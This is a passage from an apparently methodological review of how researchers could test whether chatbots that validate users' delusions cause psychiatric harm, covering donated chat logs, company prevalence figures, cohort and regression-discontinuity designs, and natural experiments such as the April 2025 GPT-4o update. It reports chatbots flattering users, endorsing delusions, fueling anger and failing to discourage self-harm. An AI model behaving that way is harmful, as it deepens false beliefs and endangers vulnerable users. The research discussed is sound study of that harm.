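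Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they had no experimental manipulation. They argue that inducing long delusional episodes would be unethical, and that analyzing the order of events was the best available approximation to a stronger causal method. Order provides some evidence, since a later reply cannot influence an earlier message, but it does not help when a worsening illness comes before both the message and the reply.

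The paper describes the results as the first quantitative evidence that people and chatbots "can form feedback loops of delusion". The data support only the weaker wording in Mehta and colleagues' summary on the project's website, which describes the results as "consistent with feedback loops".

The researchers could test for a hidden state, such as an emerging illness, by adding signs of it to their statistical model. Many of the logs include the time of each message, so the team could account for long nights of unbroken chatting or a sudden increase in messages. If the chatbot's apparent influence then became much weaker, illness would be a more likely explanation.

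### Labels made with the last reply in view

The labels are another problem. Gemini labeled each user message in the context of the three preceding messages, which normally included the chatbot's last two replies. Suppose a chatbot writes, "You have discovered time travel. Shall we tell the space agencies?" and the user answers, "Yes, let's do it tonight." The answer looks delusional only because of the question, and would look harmless after a question about booking a restaurant. The user's label therefore depends partly on the chatbot's message, and that dependence may show up in the model as influence.

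One endorsement by the chatbot raises the estimated chance of a delusional user message by 3.4 percentage points. If seeing the endorsement changed Gemini's label on one user message in 30, that alone would produce an increase of about this size. The timing is also consistent with this explanation. Given the estimated half-life, about 82% of the chatbot's direct influence on the user falls on the next two user messages, which are the ones Gemini labeled with the chatbot's message in view.

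Moore and colleagues tried to limit this by instructing Gemini to base its decision on the message itself and to use earlier messages only when the meaning was unclear. Nobody knows how well Gemini followed that instruction. The check by human raters cannot settle this, because the raters saw the same three messages and could have been swayed in the same way.

Some of these context-dependent labels are correct. A user who answers yes to a plan based on a delusion may really believe the delusion, and the chatbot may have encouraged that belief. Removing the context would avoid the false link but miss some true cases.

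The researchers could therefore have Gemini label every user message again, showing it only that user's earlier messages. They could also replace the chatbot's preceding replies with neutral ones and count how many labels change. If the estimated influence on users stayed near 0.53 under blinded labeling, label dependence would be a poor explanation for it. If the estimate fell close to zero, the main result would depend on how the labels were made.

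### A large number of messages from a few people

One participant's log contains 31% of all the messages, and two logs together contain 48%. The five smallest together contain less than 1%. Averages across all messages can therefore mostly describe one or two people. For example, chatbots expressed romantic interest in about 22% of all their messages, but the average is 9.1% when each participant counts equally.

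The statistical model allows for differences between people, but the size of those differences is estimated from only 19 people, and more messages from the same people would not help much. Because there were so few people, Mehta and colleagues advise caution about their finding that the chatbots' influence on users varied less from person to person than the users' influence on chatbots did.

The team could learn more from the existing logs by leaving out one person at a time and fitting the model to the other 18. They could then test whether including the chatbot's messages improves predictions for the person left out. An improvement for nearly everyone would be much more convincing than a single test on all the messages together.

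Mehta and colleagues say that their findings hold for people who had fairly severe delusions and donated their logs, and may not hold for chatbot users in general. They add that even a very small share of chatbot users can amount to thousands of people. That is a good reason to study severe cases, but it does not show what share of users is at risk.

The studies also do not isolate the effect of validation. The model compares replies that endorse a delusion with all other replies, including corrections, refusals and answers to unrelated requests, such as recipes. A user who asks for a recipe is unlikely to say anything delusional next, whatever the chatbot writes. Mehta and colleagues list refusals and corrections as a subject for future work.

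### Logs from people who stayed well

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) did include a comparison group in *AI Psychosis*, but its members were simulated. They began with 1,166 Reddit users who had each posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feeling detached from reality. They used propensity scores to match these people with users of forums about subjects such as cooking and engineering. GPT-5-nano, a small language model, then imitated individual users based on five of each user's posts, and talked to one of three chatbots for 34 turns.

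Software scored how much each simulated user's messages resembled posts from the first set of forums. The scores rose for simulated users based on people from those forums and stayed level or fell for the others. The rise was much smaller when the researchers had the chatbot take the current score into account in its replies. The comparison group shows that long conversations with these chatbots do not push every simulated user in the same direction.

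However, GPT-5-nano wrote all the "user" messages, so the rising scores may show how a language model continues a troubled character, which could differ greatly from how a person's beliefs change. The comparison group also has a weakness that a study of real logs should avoid. A simulated user who talks about cooking gives the chatbot no false belief to endorse, so the two groups differ in what they say as well as in how they are affected.

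A better comparison would use real people who voiced similar odd beliefs, only some of whom became ill. Researchers could ask heavy chatbot users in general for their logs, without mentioning harm, then find the first message in which each person stated an implausible belief and compare the chatbot's replies to those messages. They would use the first message because a person who becomes ill will later write many more delusional messages, giving the chatbot many more chances to validate them.

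Suppose chatbots endorsed that first belief for 60% of the people who later became ill and 40% of those who did not. The odds ratio would be 2.25, and researchers would need about 97 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about ten times the existing sample in total, and half would have to be people who stayed well. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share confirmed cases along with worrying conversations that led to no reported harm. The conversations without reported harm could supply many of the missing comparisons. Since a chatbot's replies vary partly by chance, some users with similar beliefs would also have received different answers for reasons unrelated to their health.

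### Dates from outside the log

Moore and colleagues had no official diagnoses or medical outcomes, so neither study can show whether delusional messages led to a crisis. The logs also don't show what happened while the user was offline. A person may have stopped sleeping or begun to frighten their family a week before they told the chatbot anything strange.

As in a self-controlled study, researchers could date the first fixed belief from what patients and relatives remember, and any urgent care from medical records. If the chatbot's endorsements became frequent only after relatives had noticed a fixed belief, those endorsements could not have started it, though they might have made it worse. If endorsements came weeks before the belief, while the person was still sleeping and working normally, an emerging illness would be a less convincing explanation for it.

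The clinical dates would also help interpret the half-lives, because Mehta and colleagues measured influence in turns, and a user can take ten turns in five minutes or over several days. With dated outcomes, they could test whether validation in one week predicts a firmer belief or a hospital admission in the next. Their model needs only the labels, so clinicians and analysts could combine labels with dates without sharing the text of private chats.

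## Using a company's own records to follow users over time

The 19 donated logs came only from people who had shown signs of delusions. Chatbot companies also have records of conversations with users who voiced a strange idea and stayed well, and they know which model version wrote each reply. So far, they have mostly published counts of worrying conversations, which cannot show whether the chatbot contributed to anyone's illness, but the same records could support much stronger studies.

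### What OpenAI and Anthropic have counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, the figure that Bergson and colleagues compared with their own. It also estimates that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15%, including some of the same people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) write that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users would be 560,000 people.

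People with psychosis would send such messages even if chatbots harmed nobody. Roughly one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so if ChatGPT's users were typical, more than two million of them would have it. The estimate also covers only one period, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model, so it cannot show whether such messages were more common before the switch.

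Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has studied the chatbot's behavior as well as users' apparent state. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs. They rated this potential as severe in 0.076% of conversations, a category that includes replies confirming a delusion and replies containing made-up information. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential, the most common cause was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare.

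In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Some thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Sharma and colleagues think this figure is probably too low, because people can act on a false belief without telling the chatbot. But it could be too high, since someone who thanks a chatbot for confirming a plot may have believed in the plot for years. The researchers did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so they could not check.

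Anthropic's 0.076% is the share of conversations in which the chatbot's replies were a problem, while OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of users who seemed unwell, so the similarity between the figures is a coincidence. A man who discussed the same plot in 40 conversations could count 40 times in Anthropic's figure but only once in OpenAI's.

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least moderate potential to mislead or disempower the user rose, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released two new models. They do not attribute the rise to the models, because it was gradual and the people who leave ratings may have changed. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time, a limit that any long-term study would also face.

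### How false positives distort a rare rate

Both companies relied on classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories. As with the software that looked for suicidal posts on Reddit, false positives (people flagged by mistake) can outnumber true cases. If a classifier flags 700 of a million users, or 0.07%, two very different situations could have produced that result.

| | Mostly false positives | Many missed cases |
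|---|---|---|
| Users who really show signs | 200 | 1,400 |
| Of these, flagged | 160 (80%) | 700 (50%) |
| Other users flagged by mistake | 540 (0.054%) | 0 |
| Total flagged | 700 | 700 |
| True rate | 0.02% | 0.14% |

In the first situation, the classifier is right about more than 99.9% of the users without signs, yet over three-quarters of its flags are wrong. The true rate is seven times higher in the second. Researchers who know how often the classifier errs can correct for this:

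true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. Clinicians could estimate the share of false flags by reviewing a few hundred flagged users. Missed cases are much harder to count. Among 10,000 unflagged users, a reviewer would find about seven missed cases in the second situation and probably none or one in the first.

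OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says it has to accept some false positives to catch enough true cases, but it does not give its error rates. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a human's. On their four-level scale, a "moderate" conversation labeled "severe" falls within that margin, but many such mistakes would inflate the rate of severe cases.

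False positives also make changes in the number of true cases look smaller. If true cases in the first situation doubled from 200 to 400, the classifier would flag about 860 people instead of 700, an increase of only 23%.

Classifier errors can also make heavy users look ill. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* that if one flagged message is enough to flag a whole conversation, long conversations are more likely to be false positives. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, it will flag 1% of harmless conversations with ten messages and 18% of those with 200. Researchers studying heavy use could mistake that difference for an effect of the chatbot.

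### Following ChatGPT's heaviest voice users

Phang and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and MIT, followed users over time to study emotional attachment, not delusions. Half of their project was the four-week randomized trial. For the other half, starting in late 2024, they identified each day's 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode and kept them in the study as "power users". They compared them with randomly chosen voice users.

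Classifiers searched over 3 million conversations for cues such as loneliness, requests for support and pet names, without anyone reading the text. Power users' conversations contained more of these cues, but even among power users, a small minority accounted for most of the cues. In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were slightly more likely than other users to call ChatGPT a friend, though most people in both groups did not.

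The team then tracked about 6,000 power users who wrote mainly in English. For each user with at least 14 days of use, roughly half the group, they fitted a straight line to the share of conversations containing each cue. Most lines were flat or sloped downward, but a small group of users had lines that sloped upward. Phang and colleagues write that they knew too little about these users to tell whether the model or events in their lives had caused the increases.

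The downward slopes may reflect regression to the mean, because people entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, which may also have been unusually emotional. Leaving out each person's first week or two would reduce this problem.

The study shows that a company can follow thousands of people without staff reading their conversations. The researchers stored only the classifier's labels, linked to an internal user number. If a company labeled conversations as they happened, it could delete the text on schedule and keep the labels for years.

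### A cohort built from chat logs

A cohort study follows a defined group of people and records who becomes ill. For research on validation, the cohort should include people who told a chatbot something delusional, whether or not they later had a crisis. A company could find them in a random sample of adult accounts that are at least six months old. Each person would enter the study when they first stated an implausible belief as fact. Records from the earlier months would help exclude people who had voiced such beliefs before, and would show how much each person had been writing and at what hours.

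A classifier could find these first statements, and clinicians could check a sample. Both should see only the user's messages, to avoid the labeling problem in the analysis of the donated logs.

Follow-up should start just before the chatbot first replies to the belief. As in the emulated trial of AI use and depression, researchers should not group people by what happens after that point. A month of the chatbot validating the belief would look safe if only people who stayed out of the hospital could complete it.

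A second classifier would score each chatbot reply on whether it affirmed the belief, added to it, avoided it, questioned it or suggested getting help. The classifier should not see what the user wrote next, since an alarming answer could affect the score. Researchers should date the scores so they can tell a single careless reply from weeks of encouragement.

The best outcome to measure would be a psychiatric emergency visit or admission within 90 days, taken from health records. Suppose 1% of people whose beliefs the chatbot questioned had such a visit or admission, and 1.5% of those whose beliefs it affirmed did. The study would need about 7,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company could find that many quickly, but linking them to health records might take much longer.

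Later delusional messages would be easier to collect as an outcome, but they would be a worse measure. A chatbot that plays along may lead people to write more about a belief without making them more convinced of it. Researchers also can see such messages only from people who keep writing.

Users who stop writing may have recovered, gone to the hospital or switched to another chatbot. Health records would show which of them had a crisis. Without those records, researchers could give extra weight to similar users who stayed. If half of the users who wrote all night about being watched stopped using the chatbot, each one who stayed would count as two. This works only if the logs contain whatever made people leave, and they may not show a sudden hospital admission.

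A company's records will also be missing some exposure, because people delete chats, open second accounts and use other companies' products. Researchers could ask some participants about their other chatbot use to estimate how much the study misses.

### When replies respond to an illness and also affect it

A chatbot's validation of a user at any one time may depend on how ill the user already is, and may also affect how ill the user becomes. Ordinary adjustment cannot solve this problem. If researchers ignore how convinced users were of their beliefs before each reply, they may blame the chatbot for an illness it only responded to. But if they adjust for conviction throughout, their estimate leaves out any harm that earlier replies did by making users more convinced.

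In an invented example, a coin toss decides whether a chatbot validates each person's belief in the first week. There are 10,000 people in each group. By the end of the week, 60% of the validated group are highly convinced, compared with 20% of the other group. In the second week, the chatbot validates the beliefs of 80% of the highly convinced people and 20% of everyone else. Highly convinced people have a 10% risk of a crisis and everyone else has a 2% risk, whatever the chatbot says in the second week.

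| | Highly convinced after week 1 | Less convinced | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated in both weeks | 4,800 people, 480 crises | 800 people, 16 crises | 5,600 people, 496 crises (8.9%) |
| Validated in neither week | 400 people, 40 crises | 6,400 people, 128 crises | 6,800 people, 168 crises (2.5%) |
| Both weeks, after weighting | 6,000 people, 600 crises | 4,000 people, 80 crises | 10,000 people, 680 crises (6.8%) |
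| Neither week, after weighting | 2,000 people, 200 crises | 8,000 people, 160 crises | 10,000 people, 360 crises (3.6%) |

If the chatbot had validated everyone's beliefs in both weeks, 6.8% would have had a crisis, compared with 3.6% if it had never done so, which is a ratio of 1.9. A simple comparison of the first two rows overstates this ratio as 3.6. Comparing only people who were equally convinced misses the effect entirely, since the risk is 10% in both rows of the first column and 2% in both rows of the second.

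The weighted rows recover that answer through a marginal structural model, a method that James Robins and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Researchers estimate how likely each person was to receive the replies they actually received, given everything recorded up to that point. They then weight each person by the inverse of that probability, multiplied across the weeks:

weight = 1 / [P(reply in week 1) × P(reply in week 2, given the reply and the user's state in week 1) × …]

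In the table, a highly convinced person had an 80% chance of more validation, so each one who received it counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 people. A less convinced person had a 20% chance, so each one who received it counts as five. The table omits the first week's weights because the coin toss makes them the same for everyone. Weighting removes the effect of people's conviction on which replies they get, but keeps the effect of the first week's replies on their conviction.

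The method has changed conclusions in medicine. Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000) studied the early HIV drug zidovudine, which doctors tended to give to sicker patients. Men who took it died at 3.6 times the rate of men who did not. Adjusting for their health at the start lowered the ratio to 2.3. A marginal structural model that also accounted for later changes in their health gave a ratio of 0.7, which suggests that the drug protected them.

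Nobody seems to have applied such a model to chatbot logs, but the logs would suit it in one respect, because a company can save everything a chatbot responds to. That input consists of the conversation, stored memories, the user's settings and the company's own instructions. Once researchers have accounted for all of it, in principle no hidden fact about the user could explain both the reply and the crisis. Medical records can miss such facts, as when a doctor prescribes a drug because a patient looks exhausted but never writes that down.

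In practice, researchers would have to reduce a long conversation to a few measurements, such as how certain the user sounds and how late it is, and could leave out something that matters. Some weights may also become very large. If 99% of the most convinced users received validation, each of the few who did not would count as 100 people, and a single crisis among them could change the result.

### Scoring model versions without exposing anyone

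Before each model version is released, researchers can test how often it validates delusions. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the 19 donated logs. They gave each model the conversation up to a user's message, asked it for a reply and had a language model score that reply. They then moved on to the next message in the original log. Unlike most tests of this kind, which use simulated users, *DelusionEval* uses messages that deluded people wrote.

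The original chatbots had shown delusion-related behavior, such as endorsing a user's false belief, in 86.2% of the scored replies. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same conversations again, its rate was 50.3%. GPT-5.4, a newer model, scored 15.6%, and one version of Grok scored about 70%. The fairest comparison for GPT-5.4 is the new run of GPT-4o, because the researchers had chosen these conversations for their bad replies. (GPT-4o had also written only about two-thirds of the originals.)

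Long conversations made some behavior worse. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. A company that tested only short exchanges would therefore underestimate how often its heaviest users receive such replies.

Clinicians can also judge replies directly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an October 2025 audit in which psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. GPT-5 was better at recognizing mental health problems, but it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In a separate review for OpenAI, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of the ratings, so clinicians can often disagree even when they rate a model's behavior carefully.

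Researchers running a cohort study could use these tests to measure exposure, by assigning each user the score of the chatbot version they were using. This would take less work than scoring every reply, and the score would not depend on how ill the user was. But the scores are not evidence of harm, because no one talks to the model during the test. In DelusionEval, the user's messages were written in reply to the original chatbot, so they stay the same even if the new model has just told the user to see a doctor. A real person might have calmed down, argued or gone to a more agreeable chatbot.

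### Three kinds of chance in a company's records

Statistical adjustment is never fully convincing, so researchers should look for cases where something close to chance determined what a user received. A company's records contain at least three such cases.

| Source of chance | How companies already use it | Use for studying harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of new versions on some users | OpenAI has used them to choose between versions of GPT-4o | A proposal: compare the same users' later mental health |
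| Random variation between replies | It occurs in ordinary chatbot use | A proposal: compare users who had the same chance of validation |
| A cutoff for switching to a safer model | OpenAI has rerouted sensitive conversations since 2025 | A proposal: compare users just above and just below the cutoff |

### The test that favored a sycophantic GPT-4o

In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. After automated tests and trials by staff, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which replies they preferred and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the update. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched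 the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, add that OpenAI tested several candidate versions on users. Users preferred the replies of the winner, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate people. OpenAI withdrew HH within days of release and returned to a version called GG, which the reporters also describe as sycophantic.

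The A/B test randomly assigned some people to a more sycophantic chatbot, but nobody checked whether it affected their mental health. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. If it still has the records, it could search them now. Researchers would compare everyone assigned to HH with everyone assigned to the existing version, including people who barely used either. Because assignment was random, loneliness or an emerging illness could explain a difference between the groups only by chance. The analysis would not expose anyone to anything new.

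The test was probably too small to show an effect on psychosis itself. If it had included a million people in each group for two weeks, each group would have had about ten first episodes at the pooled rate from Jongsma and colleagues. A study would need more than twice as many to detect a doubling. Signs of psychosis or mania in conversations are more common. At 0.07%, the classifier would flag about 700 people in each group in a week, and researchers could detect a rise in flags of about 15%. But if three-quarters of the flags were false, the true rate would have to rise by about two-thirds to produce that rise in flags.

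Researchers would also struggle to attribute a difference to validation alone, because OpenAI says the update changed how the model used memory and recent information, as well as how it learned from users' ratings. If HH kept people up later, lost sleep could explain a rise in crises.

New tests raise the separate ethical problem of consent. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and opt in to it. OpenAI has since said that it will try some updates on volunteers first. Volunteers may be hardier or more curious than other users, but if the company assigned them to versions at random, it could still compare the groups fairly.

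### Replies that differ by luck

A chatbot generates a reply one word or part of a word at a time, usually with some randomness. Two people who sent the same messages could therefore get different replies, one affirming a delusion and the other questioning it.

A company could estimate how likely each delusional message was to receive validation by giving the same model the same input 100 more times and scoring the replies automatically, without anyone reading them. If 40 of the replies affirmed the belief, the user had about a 40% chance of validation. Among users with the same chance, researchers would then compare those who received validation with those who did not. They would leave out messages that almost always or almost never drew validation, because chance had little effect on those replies. The same probabilities could serve as the weights in a marginal structural model, so researchers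 would not have to estimate them from a summary of the conversation.

This comparison could test the influence on users that Mehta and colleagues estimated from the donated logs, because chance determines the chatbot's replies and a user's worsening illness therefore cannot explain them. Researchers would need about 900 people in each group to detect an effect of that size, as long as the classifier labeled the user's next message without seeing the chatbot's reply.

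One reply probably has only a tiny effect on a person's risk of a crisis, so researchers would have to combine many replies to each person. If a user rejected a reply and asked for another, researchers should still count the first one, because the choice to ask again was not random. The company also needs to have kept the exact model, its instructions and the user's stored memories, because rerunning the conversation with a later model would give the wrong probabilities.

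### Users just above and just below a cutoff

In September 2025, OpenAI said it had begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which it considered safer (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). If the system does this when a distress score passes a cutoff, researchers can compare users just above and just below the cutoff, a design known as regression discontinuity.

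Suppose the cutoff is 80 out of 100. People who score 79 and 81 are probably about equally distressed, but only those who score 81 get the safer model. If 3% of people just below the cutoff and 2% of those just above it had a psychiatric emergency in the next month, the safer model would probably be the reason. About 3,800 people in each group would be enough to detect that difference.

Someone who scores 79 may well score 85 a minute later, so researchers should group people by their first score near the cutoff and accept that the effect will look smaller because some people later cross it. They also need to know what else the system does at 80. If it also shows a crisis hotline number, the comparison measures the combined effect of both measures. The result would apply to people near the cutoff and might not hold for someone whose messages score 99.

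An ethics board should find this design easy to approve, because the company set the cutoff to protect users and researchers would only study the consequences. Outside researchers would need the company's scores and the dates of any changes to the cutoff.

### Linking conversations to health records

All of these designs would be stronger with data on medical outcomes, which chatbot companies do not have. UCSF (2026) announced in January that its psychiatrists would work with Stanford researchers to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health history and treatment records. By the fall, according to UCSF Magazine, the team was inviting patients at the university's psychiatry and behavioral health clinics to send in their logs. The team has not reported results.

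The project's first aim is to find markers of illness in the logs, such as a change in the words people use or in how much they write. Sarma, who leads it, told UCSF that companies could use such markers to restrict access or alert a child's parents. A marker can be useful even if the chatbot had nothing to do with the illness. Studying cause would require a further step, such as checking whether the chatbot's validation came before or after the first symptoms in a patient's record.

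Because all the participants are psychiatric patients, the project cannot show how many chatbot users become ill. It will also miss people who never seek treatment, and patients who distrust their doctors may refuse to send logs. But it has clinical diagnoses and dates, which the studies of donated logs lacked.

A larger study could start with the company's records and link them to hospital records for users who agree. An independent office would match the records by name and birth date. The company would send that office only dated scores for the replies, and the hospitals would send only dated diagnoses. Researchers would receive the matched data with each user identified by a code number. The company would not learn who had been in the hospital, and nobody would have to read the chats. Matching would be more reliable in countries such as Denmark, where every resident has a national identity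 number that hospitals use. Users would still have to provide that number, because chatbot accounts normally lack it.

Requiring consent would bias the sample because it could miss people who are already paranoid. To avoid this, researchers should ask for consent when people open an account or at another time unrelated to their mental health. They would also need to invite many more people than the study requires. If 5% of users agreed, a study that needed 15,400 people would have to invite more than 300,000.

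### What the law gives outside researchers

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them and pass it to a researcher. California's privacy law gives residents a similar right. Researchers can therefore collect donated logs without the company's cooperation, but a user's copy may lack the model's hidden instructions, the distress scores or a record of which A/B test the user was in.

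The EU's Digital Services Act goes further. Since October 2025, it has let researchers approved by a national regulator request unpublished data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern a systemic risk, a category that includes serious harm to mental well-being. But lawmakers wrote the act before ChatGPT existed, and its data access rule applies only to services that the European Commission has designated. If the Commission treats a chatbot as a search engine, the company could argue that private conversations without a web search fall outside the rule. Companies can also ask the regulator to narrow a request that would expose trade secrets.

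Federal law in the US gives outside researchers no comparable right. Hospitals can release records for research with a patient's permission or an ethics board's waiver, but neither obliges a chatbot company to release its own records. From July 2027, a California law will require companies that run companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those totals will be of little use for studying causes, because they will rise if more users are in distress or if the company gets better at detecting distress.

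For most of these studies, outside researchers will therefore need a company's agreement, and the company has a financial interest in the result. As one safeguard, the researchers could publish their protocol and analysis code in advance. The company could then run the code on its own servers, with an independent auditor checking that the company left no users out. Their contract with the company should also let the researchers publish whatever they find.

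## Changes to ChatGPT and companion apps as natural experiments

Companies often change a chatbot for all its users within a day or two. Such a change is a natural experiment if the company chose the date for reasons unrelated to its users' mental state. One person's loneliness or emerging illness does not affect when OpenAI replaces a model, so confounding by indication or reverse causation could not easily explain a sudden increase in crises on that day. Outside researchers can study these changes without the company's records if they know the date and can count outcomes from other sources, such as hospital admissions or public posts.

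Even a well-timed change can teach researchers about validation only if it makes the chatbot validate more or less often and alters little else. Researchers also need to measure outcomes the same way before and after the change. If psychiatrists start asking about chatbots the week a scandal breaks, recorded cases will rise even if no more people are ill.

The usual analysis is an interrupted time series, which compares an outcome after a dated event with what the earlier trend predicted:

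expected outcome on day t = a + b × t + c × after + d × (days since the change)

Here "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, and the days since the change are 0 until it happens. *b* is the earlier trend, *c* is the sudden jump, and *d* is the change in slope. The trend accounts for steady growth in chatbot use, but other events at about the same time can be mistaken for effects of the change unless researchers have a comparison group that experienced those events but not the change.

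### Thirty disruptions of AI companions

The largest study of this kind is about people whose AI companions changed or disappeared. Do and colleagues searched for news of changes to 79 widely used apps, and of shutdowns elsewhere. They found 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 of them, a company withdrew a whole service, a character or a model. In others, the companion stayed but lost something, as when Replika removed erotic role-play or the app Chai hid conversations more than 14 days old.

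Nineteen of the disruptions had a clear date and enough Reddit activity to analyze. The researchers collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums about the apps, covering the 90 days before each disruption and the 14 days after it. Software like that used in the Replika study estimated what share of each day's posts expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. A word list measured how emotionally intense and how positive the grief-related language was.

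They also collected posts from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. If a holiday or a celebrity's suicide changed the mood across Reddit, the change should appear in these forums too. The mental health forum is an imperfect control because people who have just lost a companion may also post there. That would make the estimated effect too small.

For disruption *i* on day *t*, the model for each kind of distress is:

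log-odds of distress = baselineᵢ + trendᵢ × t + controls + θᵢ × after + ψᵢ × (days since the disruption)

The jump is θᵢ and the change in slope is ψᵢ. Do and colleagues estimated all 19 disruptions together in a hierarchical model, which assumes that the jumps vary around an average for each type of disruption. An estimate based on few posts therefore moves toward the average for its type. The table gives their main results, converted from log-odds to percentages.

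| Language expressing | Change in odds after an average disruption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |

Grief-related language also became more intense by 0.23 standard deviations, though its interval also includes zero. Do and colleagues kept such results because they used a different rule, which aims for no more than 5% of reported effects to be in the wrong direction. They did not report an average jump in depression or loneliness.

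These changes are small in absolute terms. If 1% of posts expressed suicidal thoughts before a disruption, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 1.11%, or roughly one extra post in 900. The jump in stress also seemed to fade. At the estimated slope, it would disappear in about two weeks, although the interval for the slope includes zero.

Disruptions that took away part of the relationship had larger effects than those that only made the companion worse or less convenient. The increase in the odds of suicidal language was 45.6% larger (10.2% to 90.9%), and the increase for loneliness was 35.2% larger (2.7% to 77.4%). The increase for loneliness was also 49.2% larger (7.2% to 108%) when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations, than when it offered some. Only eight of the original 30 disruptions left the relationship intact,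 and only eight came with any help, so each comparison depends on few events.

### How the choice of events and posts affects the result

Do and colleagues included a disruption only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly, unless people had lost access completely. An update that users accepted calmly would have been left out, so the average probably overstates the effect of a typical update. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that future studies choose events without looking at users' reactions.

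An update may also change who posts. It brings angry and grieving users to a forum they rarely visit, so the share of distressed posts can rise even if nobody's state of mind has changed much. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) studied posts from before and after the app removed erotic role-play. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). Those percentages imply that total posts roughly tripled, from about 3,100 to 9,700. When the team read 100 posts about serious problems such as depression, 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles, and 32 blamed changes to Replika.

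Following the same accounts before and after a change would distinguish new arrivals from existing users who became more distressed. Do and colleagues reported only daily totals for whole forums, which protects users' privacy but rules out this check. Their study did not need formal ethical review under the national guidelines that applied to them.

Disruptions can also be hard to date. The companion app Soulmate announced its shutdown about a week in advance, so some users were probably grieving before the service ended. If researchers count that week as "before", the jump at the shutdown will look too small. The model allows only one date per disruption, so it does not treat the announcement, the change and any later reversal as separate events.

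### Why distress after a loss does not show that the companion was harmful

A study of removals can miss whether a companion was helping or harming a user if it measures only short-term distress. One hypothetical user is less lonely because of her companion, and when the company shuts it down she becomes as lonely as she was before she had it. Another has stopped seeing her friends because of her companion. She is miserable for a month after the shutdown, then starts calling them again and ends up happier than she had been in a year. Both users are more distressed in the first 14 days.

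Distress after an AI companion is removed is evidence that people were attached to it and that the company should have handled the change more carefully. It doesn't show whether having the companion was good or bad for them, just as the irritability smokers often feel after quitting doesn't show whether cigarettes are good or bad for them. To learn whether having the companion was harmful, researchers would need to follow the same people for many months and compare their eventual state with that of similar people who kept theirs.

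The trial that paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks found a small improvement in well-being, but its participants had agreed to leave and knew they could return, unlike people who lose a companion chatbot without warning. Removing a chatbot also ends the late nights, the company and every kind of reply at once, so even a long study of removals would provide little evidence about the effects of validation in particular.

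### Four days of a more sycophantic GPT-4o

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed a behavior relevant to this question. OpenAI wrote that the new version flattered users and was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so for the first day or two most users and doctors had no reason to expect anything unusual.

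OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the update for four days or slightly more, but the period when all users had it in its original form lasted less than three days.

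At the pooled rate of 26.6 first psychotic episodes per 100,000 person-years, one million users would have about three first episodes in four days by chance. If the update doubled the risk, they would have about six. A health system covering those million people would need to record at least eight for the excess to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even if the risk doubled, the chance of recording that many would be less than one in four, so the health system would probably miss the increase.

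The next table shows what would give an 80% chance of detecting an increase. It assumes every person covered uses ChatGPT and years of earlier records have established the normal rate almost exactly.

| Increase in first episodes | Cases expected without any effect | Users needed if the change lasts four days | Duration needed with one million users |
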